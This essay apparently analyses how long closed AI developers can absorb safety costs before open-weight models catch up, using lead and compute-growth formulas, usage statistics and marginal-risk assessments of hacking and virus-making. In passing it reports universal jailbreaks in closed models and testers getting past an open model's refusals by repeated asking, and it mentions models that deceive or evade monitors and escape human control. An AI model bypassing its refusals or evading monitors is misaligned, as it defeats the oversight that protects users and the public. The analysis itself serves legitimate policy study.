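Capability can be measured in months, where one month is the amount that closed models normally improve in a month. The best open-weight model starts *L* months behind. A safety requirement then slows closed developers by a fraction *k*, so they make only 1 − *k* months of progress in each calendar month. The requirement doesn't bind open-weight developers, who carry on at the normal speed. The lead therefore shrinks by *k* months every month, and it is gone after

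*T* = *L* / *k* months.

If closed developers have a four-month lead and stop completely, open-weight models catch up in four months. If closed developers slow down by 25% instead, catching up takes 16 months, and at 10% it takes 40. A 10% slowdown that began in January 2027 would therefore let open-weight models catch up in May 2030. After that, closed developers would have to give up customers or press the government to drop the requirement.

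The result depends on the size of the lead, which is uncertain. Epoch AI also put the lead in early 2026 at 8 points on its capabilities index. If closed models gain 15 points a year, slightly more than their recent pace, they need 6.4 months to gain 8 points. A 25% slowdown would then last about 26 months instead of 16.

### When open developers copy the frontier

The formula assumes that open-weight developers would improve just as fast if the closed ones slowed down. But they get some of their progress from closed models, by training on the models' answers or by learning which methods work. Suppose they owe a share *d* of their progress to copying, and that this share slows down along with the frontier. They then make 1 − *dk* months of progress per month, and the lead lasts

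*T* = *L* / (*k*(1 − *d*)) months.

| Slowdown of closed models | Lead of 4 months, nothing copied | Lead of 6.4 months, nothing copied | Lead of 4 months, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 months | 6.4 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 64 months | 80 months |

If open-weight developers copied nine tenths of their progress from the frontier, a 25% slowdown could last more than 13 years before they caught up. At *d* = 1 they would never catch up, because anything that slowed the frontier would slow them equally. Nobody has measured *d*, so the true figure could be several times the one in the table.

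If frontier development stopped completely, the formula would be too optimistic. Open-weight developers could still copy the existing closed models, and could probably match them in about four months however much they relied on copying. Surpassing them would be harder. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it copied, for about 3% of the computing. But it also notes that distillation alone does not give a developer higher capabilities than the copied model has. Developers who depended entirely on copying therefore could not easily pass a frontier that had stopped.

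Some evidence suggests that developers improve faster when they are behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the categories where they lag the frontier. The estimated coefficient is 0.48, where zero would mean that lagging made no difference, and it is positive for 10 of the 12 developers. The developers may be copying the leaders or working hardest on their own weak points. Either way, open-weight developers would gain less extra speed as they got closer to the frontier, so the last month of a lead might take longer to close than the first.

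### A requirement that takes a fixed share of computing

Some safety measures use up resources without adding a further delay every month. For example, a developer might have to spend a constant share of its computing on monitoring and testing. To convert that share into months of delay, we need to know how quickly the developer's resources grow.

Researchers use the term "effective computing" for the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. A method that gets the same result with half the computing counts as a doubling of effective computing.

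Let effective computing grow by a factor *r* each year, and let a requirement divert a constant share *f* of it to safety. The developer is left with 1 − *f* of what it would have had. It reaches any given capability later, once growth has made up the difference. After *t* years, growth has multiplied its resources by *r*ᵗ, so the delay is the value of *t* for which (1 − *f*)*r*ᵗ = 1:

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*r*) years.

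A reasonable starting value for *r* is 15, which is a factor of 5 from hardware times a factor of 3 from software. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 5.7 for Anthropic and 4.2 for OpenAI, although both companies use part of that computing to serve customers rather than train models. The factor of 3 for software comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023.

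At this rate, devoting 20% of computing to safety delays a developer by one month, and devoting 50% delays it by about three. Devoting about 59% uses up a four-month lead. Effective computing grows about 2.5-fold in four months, and a developer that gives up 59% has 41% left, or about 1/2.5 of the original amount.

This is a large allowance. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. Even if all of that came out of the computing OpenAI uses to improve its models, the delay would be about 25 days.

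The delay also stays constant over time. A developer that always gives half its computing to safety reaches each capability about three months late, so it permanently keeps the remaining month of its lead. A 25% slowdown, by contrast, adds three months of delay every year, and the lead runs out after 16 months.

A requirement's effect therefore depends on whether the delay it causes keeps growing. A three-month test before each release sets the developer back three months only once, provided it can train its next model during the test. A single two-week pause sets it back half a month. A two-week pause every quarter slows it by 15% and would use up a four-month lead in 26 months.

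A limit on the growth of computing also slows closed models, even if it looks like a fixed rule. If a treaty held the hardware factor to 3 a year instead of 5, and each doubling of effective computing brings the same amount of progress, closed models would improve 19% more slowly. Open-weight models outside the treaty would then catch up in 21 months. Closed models would also slow down if safety took a growing share of the budget. If the share left for improving them halved every year, their lead would last less than 16 months.

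### How fast does effective computing grow?

The software factor is the least certain number in this calculation. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates it at only about 1.6 times a year, but with model size and data held fixed. Epoch AI argues that much of the gain comes from better data. Its best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

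MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less training compute. For each capability level, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average is 60. The forecast for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

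| Software progress per year | *r*, with hardware at 5× | Delay if 20% goes to safety | Delay if 50% goes to safety | Share that uses up four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 8 | 1.3 months | 4.0 months | 50% |
| 3× (the 2024 study) | 15 | 1.0 months | 3.1 months | 59% |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 50 | 0.7 months | 2.1 months | 73% |
| 20× (MIRI, forecast) | 100 | 0.6 months | 1.8 months | 78% |
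| 60× (MIRI, highest) | 300 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 85% |

These estimates are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual pairs of models and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and describes its method as quite unreliable. But the delay depends on the logarithm of *r*, so errors in the estimates have a much smaller effect on it. The highest software estimate in the table is more than 37 times the lowest, yet the delay from giving up half of all computing only falls from 4 months to 1.5. A developer could spare a large fixed share of its computing under any of these estimates.

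Followers lag less than their disadvantage in computing would predict. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. If everyone used equally good methods, a follower with a tenfold disadvantage would be about ten months behind by the same formula at *r* = 15. A lag of four months corresponds to a disadvantage of only 2.5 times. Followers must therefore make up a factor of about four in other ways, such as by learning from the leaders, and the lag could grow considerably if they lost that help.

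Gains from software also depend partly on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the innovations it tested saved far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. At the smallest scale, they made training only about eight times as efficient as an older design, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. A developer left with half its computing would therefore get somewhat less out of its software, so the true delays are probably a little longer than those in the table.

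### Capabilities that arrive in jumps

Progress is smooth in both formulas. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as how well it predicts the next word, from its capabilities, such as whether it can solve a programming problem. Performance improves steadily with more computing power, but a capability may appear abruptly, and at first only the developers with the most computing power have it.

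The lag measured in a quiet period is a poor guide to the lag after a jump in capability. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. With a lead of 8.5 months, a closed developer could sustain a 25% slowdown for 34 months, and it could use 85% of its computing for safety before losing its lead.

The formulas use the time that open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. The commentator scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Nobody can observe this gap until it has closed, so most published estimates instead measure the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Just after a jump in closed-model capability, such an estimate might be four months when the forward-looking gap is a year.

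### What users will give up

Users choose models by price as well as capability. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes research finding that open and closed models' shares of one marketplace rise and fall with their relative prices and capabilities. AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a programmer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Some users will therefore leave closed models before open-weight ones catch up, whether or not there is a safety requirement.

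Users also differ in how much they gain from a better model. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that sorts letters by postcode gains almost nothing from a newer model and won't accept any safety cost to have one. In a brief on "meek" models, which are trained on small budgets, MIT IDE (2026) expects more tasks to become like this as extra computing brings smaller improvements. But Pilz and colleagues point out that where people compete directly, even a slightly better model can bring a disproportionate reward. A trading firm, for example, might accept a heavy safety cost to stay a month ahead of its rivals.

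Other users will stay with a closed model after it loses its lead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that open-weight models compete mainly with the model itself, which is one part of a larger bundle of services. A hospital, for example, may have a support contract and a model already connected to its patient records. It would probably not switch to a downloadable model of the same quality to save a few per cent.

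This loyalty helps closed developers afford a requirement for longer than the formulas suggest. It does much less to prevent misuse, because the users who stay are not the ones the safeguards are meant to stop. An extortion gang, for example, doesn't need a support contract, so it will switch as soon as an open-weight model can do the job.

### Open developers who stop publishing

The formulas also assume that someone keeps publishing the weights of strong models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese AI companies do so. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Luong argues that these companies benefit from publishing weights because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

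Some developers known for open-weight models now keep their best models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the companies' own services. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with a score of 155.11, which Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 62 days earlier. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and was 153 days behind the closed frontier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag in April would have been about two months instead of five. A 25% slowdown that began then would have lasted 8 months instead of 20.

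One company's decision about whether to publish a model can therefore change the result more than the whole dispute over software progress does. If every capable developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month each month, and nobody could escape the requirement by downloading a model. A developer outside the requirement could still sell access to a model without safeguards, but it would be a business that could be located and that had a record of its customers.

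### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Each capability eventually becomes available to everyone, even if the best closed model always keeps the same lead over the models people can download. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain this with two effects of falling costs.

They describe a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns an investment *i* into an amount of computing, *f*ₕ(*i*), and software turns this computing into performance, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both conversions improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less every year. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model every year.

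Suppose a model that can design a new kind of computer attack costs $900 million to train, and that training costs fall by two-thirds each year. The same capability costs $300 million after one year and $100 million after two, so smaller companies can afford it. By then, the original developer can spend another $900 million on a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The developer is still far ahead, but its lead no longer prevents others from obtaining the attack.

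Publishing the weights gives small groups access to the model much sooner. They only have to wait until one developer can afford to train it and is willing to give it away, not until they can afford to train it themselves.

The peer-reviewed version, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025), also describes two factors that could change the size of the lead. The lead widens when the largest investors increase their spending faster than everyone else, as they have historically. It could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability, which is the slowdown in the first formula.

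In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues from the same pattern that policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, can concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid, requires governments to watch more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until governments had to inspect anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

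The cost of using a capability falls too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cheapest model at each level of quality. On a test of advanced science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Capabilities that are new to the frontier may therefore get cheaper fastest.

### Preventing access or preparing for it

A lag of a few months, or of any finite length, defeats a requirement meant to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals permanently. Toner's essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent such access by tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards. She is open to each measure but thinks a serious attempt to make them work indefinitely would fail, and would restrict people's freedom as it became more intrusive.

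The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Controlling them has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even this was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, whereas copying a model file requires nothing comparably scarce.

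Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make the capability less dangerous. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what a model will be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. In that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. AISI likewise describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the general approach adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread.

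Even a short lag gives defenders useful time. If they repaired 15% of the remaining serious weaknesses in their systems each month (an invented figure), they would have repaired 48% after four months, 62% after six and 86% after a year. When the open-weight model arrived, it would be able to do everything its closed predecessor could, but there would be fewer systems for it to break into.

The buffer can also be longer than the lag. Toner suggests starting it earlier through better forecasts and ending it later through limited delays to open releases. If tests gave six months' warning of a capability and open-weight models then took four months to match it, defenders would have ten months to prepare. Toner thought one buffer had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping beginners create known biological threats.

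#### Slowing down can shorten the preparation time

A requirement that slows closed developers is not necessarily a good way to gain time. The table applies the earlier formulas to a 25% slowdown, using the example of a capability that closed models would normally reach in 8 months and open-weight models in 12.

| Case | Closed model reaches it | Open-weight model reaches it | Time between them |
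|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Slowdown, nothing copied | Month 10.7 | Month 12 | 1.3 months |
| Slowdown, half copied | Month 10.7 | Month 13.7 | 3.0 months |
| Slowdown, everything copied | Month 10.7 | Month 16 | 5.3 months |

If open-weight developers work independently, the slowdown doesn't delay their model. It only removes most of the time in which defenders have the capability and criminals do not. Stockpiling masks is unaffected, since it doesn't require an advanced model. But a software company would have less than six weeks, instead of four months, to find its own flaws with the best closed model. The slowdown lengthens the time between the closed and open-weight models only when open-weight developers copy most of their progress.

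Safety work and preparation both use up a developer's lead over open-weight models. A developer that gave half its computing to safety could keep its place in the market, but it would reach each capability only about a month before the open-weight models did.

A requirement on release avoids much of this conflict. The closed developer could keep improving its model at full speed but give it to maintainers of important software before the public. Defenders would still get the capability in month 8. Delaying the public release might even push the open-weight model beyond month 12, because outsiders couldn't train on the closed model's answers until they had access to it. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for leading developers to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities, so that preparation can start as soon as possible.

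A slowdown may still be worthwhile if it also gives researchers time to learn how to control frontier models. Toner says her argument doesn't cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are. If every model above a certain level of capability were uncontrollable, falling costs would let someone less careful build and deploy one even if a leading developer declined to.

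#### When preparation is not enough

Toner also warns that a buffer might be too short for the work that has to be done in it. Electricity companies may need years to replace old control systems. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that last case, there would be no lag, because people would already have the weights.

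The value of preparation also depends on whether defence is possible. In computer security, a defender with a better model can often find a flaw before an attacker does, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Leading developers can also run many more copies of their models than an attacker can. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein structure might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. For capabilities like this, they think governments may need to restrict the research before anyone has built the model.

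## Is the bypass happening in practice?

There is good evidence that users are moving to open-weight models, mostly because of price. The evidence that criminals are using altered copies of these models is patchy, and there is almost no evidence that closed developers have weakened their own safeguards to keep customers.

### How much people use open-weight models

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model handled each request but not the text of the request.

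By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Usage jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and stayed high afterwards, so people were probably using these models for work and not just trying them out.

The open-weight share had reached about 60% by late September 2026, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights. The cloud company Vercel runs a similar gateway for finished applications. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives a share of 29% for June, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports 56% for August.

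| 2026 | Platform and source | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Vercel's gateway (Vercel) | 29% | Under 4% | At least 9.8 times |
| August | Vercel's gateway (TechCentral.ie) | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| Late September | OpenRouter (Walker) | 60% | 26% | 4.3 times |

The last column divides share of spending by share of tokens, using the two columns before it. In August, open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending and 56% of tokens, a ratio of 0.25, while closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, a ratio of 1.95.

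Closed developers still receive most of the money. Anthropic alone has received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month since December 2025. Use of closed models has also grown greatly, even as their share has fallen. OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026. If closed models handled 40% of the later figure, they processed about 66 trillion tokens a week, more than 130 times the platform's entire traffic 20 months earlier. Over the same period, the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 to $0.14. Much of the growth in the use of open-weight models is therefore probably new work that wasn't worth doing at the old price.

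#### The 61% figure

Press reports often put Chinese models at about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) gives this figure for mid-2026, and Fortune (2026) put the share above 60% in August. But *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) had reported the same number in February. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing data from CNBC, gives weekly shares of over 30% from 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The two February figures can't both be shares of the same total.

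Chinese models' share of tokens in a single week in October depends on which total is used. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, counts 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, out of 172 trillion. The other 66 trillion presumably went to models ranked too low for either count. Chinese models therefore had 82% of the tokens that the newspaper assigned to a country, but 50% of all tokens. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives them 48% for the same week, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a combined 40.3%.

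Walker reports that about two thirds of open-weight tokens run on Chinese models, so Chinese open-weight models had about 40% of OpenRouter's tokens in late September. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese models, including closed ones, at 53% in the week to 22 November (111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens).

#### What the platforms miss

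OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch. Its figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app and companies that run downloaded models on their own servers. Aubakirova and colleagues nevertheless call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models.

OpenRouter's customers also don't hold the weights, so the companies that host the models can still impose safeguards. American companies process 44% of the tokens that go to Chinese-built models. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that some users download the models themselves, but many pay a host to keep their data in the United States. The usage figures therefore show that people choose open-weight models, but not that they run them without safeguards.

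### Why the price difference is not a safety cost

People who switch mostly talk about price. According to The Decoder, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. Exame quotes Harpreet Arora of Vercel, who considers price the main reason once a model is good enough for the job. Walker says the Chinese models released in 2026 can do advanced programming work that earlier ones could not.

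The difference in price is not a good measure of what safety costs. AISI priced one long simulated attack at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are open-weight models, and safety work can't plausibly explain a 39-fold difference between them.

The same attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even if all of that paid for computing and included monitoring at the 20% overhead OpenAI reported for its own research, removing the monitoring would save about $14, or 17% of the price difference between Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro. At the 1% overhead Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers, the saving would be 84 cents, or 1% of the difference.

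The rest depends on things such as the model's size, the efficiency of the software that runs it, the developer's profit margin and any subsidy. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* relays the Financial Times' explanation that Chinese companies have cheaper energy and more efficient models. Prices also change while the model stays the same. DeepSeek announced a 75% price cut for V4-Pro in April 2026 and later made it permanent. If the cut applied equally to all tokens, the attack that cost AISI $1.19 would have cost $4.76 before it, with the same weights and safeguards. According to Global Times, DeepSeek raised the prices of its newest flagship models in August, and its usage kept growing.

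Customers also look for cheaper models from the same closed developer. Claude Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token. Nine out of ten teams that had been using Fable 5 used it less, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Some may have disliked the logging and human review that Anthropic required for Fable 5, but most of them could save money without downloading an open-weight model.

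The best sign that refusals also matter is the popularity of role-play. HackerNoon's *Beyond the Hype*, an account of the OpenRouter study, reports that role-play and storytelling made up about 52% of open-weight tokens. It suggests that these users want fewer content filters, but this is a guess about their motives. Aubakirova and colleagues mention that open-weight models are sometimes simply better at role-play. If the guess is right, many people are already avoiding a safety cost, though probably not one that a rule about weapons or cyberattacks would impose.

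### What criminals use

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Their evidence comes from the security teams of AI companies, which can see what happens on their own services. No developer sees the requests when a gang runs a model on its own computers.

Closed models will therefore make up a larger share of documented cases than of all cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 gangs use closed models and 100 use open-weight ones, and investigators identify the model in 20% of the closed cases and 1% of the open-weight ones. The public record would then contain 20 cases with closed models and one with an open-weight model.

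Few cases reach the press. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites one, a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The report is good evidence that a determined armed group can get access to closed models, but weak evidence that such groups prefer them to open ones.

The best-documented criminal use of altered open-weight models is still making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Text models have thousands of versions without safeguards, but nobody knows how many are in criminals' hands, because researchers and people annoyed by refusals download them too. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a weak source, counts more than 200,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, but this figure is even less informative because it includes ordinary adaptations, such as a version that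 drafts contracts or speaks a minority language.

Better tracing would help. Bengio and colleagues describe methods that put a distinctive pattern into a model's weights, and others that try to establish whether one model was derived from another. The patterns do not yet reliably survive changes to the model. To run the test, an investigator would also need the model or enough of its output, and a gang that breaks into a company may not leave either behind.

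Open-weight models can also help criminals attack closed ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use a downloaded model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. An attacker can make a million attempts on a private copy without anyone noticing, then try only the successful ones on the closed service. The incident would then be recorded as misuse of a closed model, even though the attacker had relied on an open-weight one.

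### Marginal risk

Even a count of crimes involving open-weight models would not show how much harm those models cause, since a criminal might have done the same thing with another tool. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, then works out how large the risk and how strong the defences would be without open models. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

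#### Breaking into a company

GLM-5.2 is a good test of whether the bypass is happening in hacking. Before its release in June 2026, a gang could already use ordinary hacking tools, jailbreak a closed model or download DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro only occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program works without its source code, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

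GLM-5.2 is more capable but no more likely to refuse. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, another nonprofit, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, so whether it refuses depends partly on how the attacker phrases the task.

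Comparing models on skill alone can underestimate the risk from a weaker model, because a low price lets an attacker try more often. At AISI's prices, $850 buys 10 attacks with Opus 4.6 or 714 with V4-Pro. If each attempt independently succeeded 1% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 0.1% with V4-Pro, the attacker would have a 10% chance of at least one success with Opus 4.6 and a 51% chance with V4-Pro. These success rates are invented, and repeated attempts don't help if the weaker model always gets stuck at the same step.

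GLM-5.2 therefore probably increased the risk a lot compared with a closed model that refuses harmful requests and is hard to jailbreak, but much less compared with the open-weight models people already had. Nobody has shown how many extra attacks it caused.

#### Making a virus

In biology, the threat is that a model helps a beginner make a known virus. Scientific papers and textbooks already contain much of the information, so the added risk comes from a model that explains it, corrects mistakes and fills gaps. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would give beginners meaningful help of this kind. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

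OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was partly a study of how much risk the release would add. The company found that a maliciously altered version might be slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available, which suggests that the release added little risk.

The evidence on GLM-5.2 is less reassuring. It refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, and it trailed closed models whose developers restrict such help by only months. If Opus 4.7 knows more but refuses to answer, GLM-5.2 can still add to the risk, because a beginner can use only the answers a model gives. However, SaferAI tested answers on a computer, not whether a beginner could carry out the laboratory work, and no documented attack settles that question.

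#### Small additions

A developer can describe almost any release as a small addition, but small additions accumulate, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise. If each new model raised the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous one, ten releases would raise it by 63%, though none looked serious alone. The order of release matters too. If two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models, the second can correctly say that its model adds nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the other or to claim that the other's release is inevitable. An assessor can avoid these problems by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as the models available at the beginning of the year.

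### Have closed developers lowered their safeguards?

Cheap open-weight models have clearly affected closed developers' prices. Dong-A Ilbo reports that American companies are responding with a wave of cheaper models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 came out. This pressure gives developers a motive to spend less on monitoring or refuse fewer requests. But it doesn't show that any developer has done so, and none named here has cited competition from open-weight models as its reason for removing a safeguard.

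Most of the observable changes were toward more safety work. The gap between open and closed models narrowed during 2025, and 12 companies published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside customers who used Astra with tools. The developers might have done even more without competition, so these changes don't show that it had no effect.

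The additional safety work hasn't obviously driven customers away either. Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet two days after Vercel added it, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models, and its share stayed between 28% and 39% afterwards. Its customers were apparently willing to pay more for a more capable model with heavier monitoring. But they are a self-selected group, since those who disliked the price or the restrictions could stay with a cheaper model.

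Competition might also encourage developers to make safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But a company would have good reason to do this to keep customers even if all its rivals offered only closed models. The jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are equally ambiguous. A developer may have weak safeguards because it feared losing customers or because it gave safety a low priority from the start.

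To test whether open-weight models caused closed developers to weaken their safeguards, a researcher could compare refusals across topics. If so, developers should relax refusals first on topics where a downloadable model has just caught up, and less on topics where closed models still lead. A developer might defend the change by arguing that a refusal protects nobody once the same help is available for free. This marginal-risk argument would be valid only if the customers it refused would really use the alternative.

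Developers' public statements about open weights also need careful reading. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's main complaint used to be the theft of its intellectual property and is now safety. Semafor quotes its chief executive as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", although he suggested testing all powerful models. He may well be right, but Anthropic would also gain customers if governments restricted its cheapest competitors.

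### How openness can help safety

Some safety research is only possible with the weights. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people may need to read its internal numbers, change them and see what happens, which a closed service normally does not allow. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on open-weight models for some of its work. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and a larger group of people looking for flaws is more likely to find them. Bengio and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed, and criminals can search for the same flaws.

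Researchers don't always need the newest model. A study of how fine-tuning removes refusals may work just as well on last year's model, which adds little to what criminals can already do. Research is therefore a strong reason to publish many models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable one immediately. The case for publishing that one is stronger if dangerous behaviour, such as evading a monitor, appears only in the most capable models.

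Open weights also limit the power of a few companies. When one developer receives more than 60% of the spending on a gateway, its decisions about price, acceptable use and which countries to serve affect many people. Bengio and colleagues argue that open weights let people in poorer regions take part in developing AI and adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. AISI adds that a provider can't alter or withdraw a model someone has already downloaded. A hospital that has tested a model thoroughly can therefore keep using that exact version, but nobody can recall a dangerous model.

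Downloadable models spread power over use more than power over development, because only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones. But customers have more choice when many companies can host the same model. Walker reports that the number of model-host combinations on OpenRouter rose from about 330 to 1,342 in the first nine months of 2026. If one host raises its prices or adds filters that interfere with a customer's work, the customer can switch hosts and keep the same model.

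#### Defence

The clearest case of an open-weight model helping a defender is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in, after closed services had blocked the company's requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Companies are also publishing models made for defence. The Next Web mentions Cisco's Antares, which looks for flaws in code, and Mistral's Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against written rules. A host could use Shieldstral to add some of the filtering that an open-weight model lacks.

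Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He also says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

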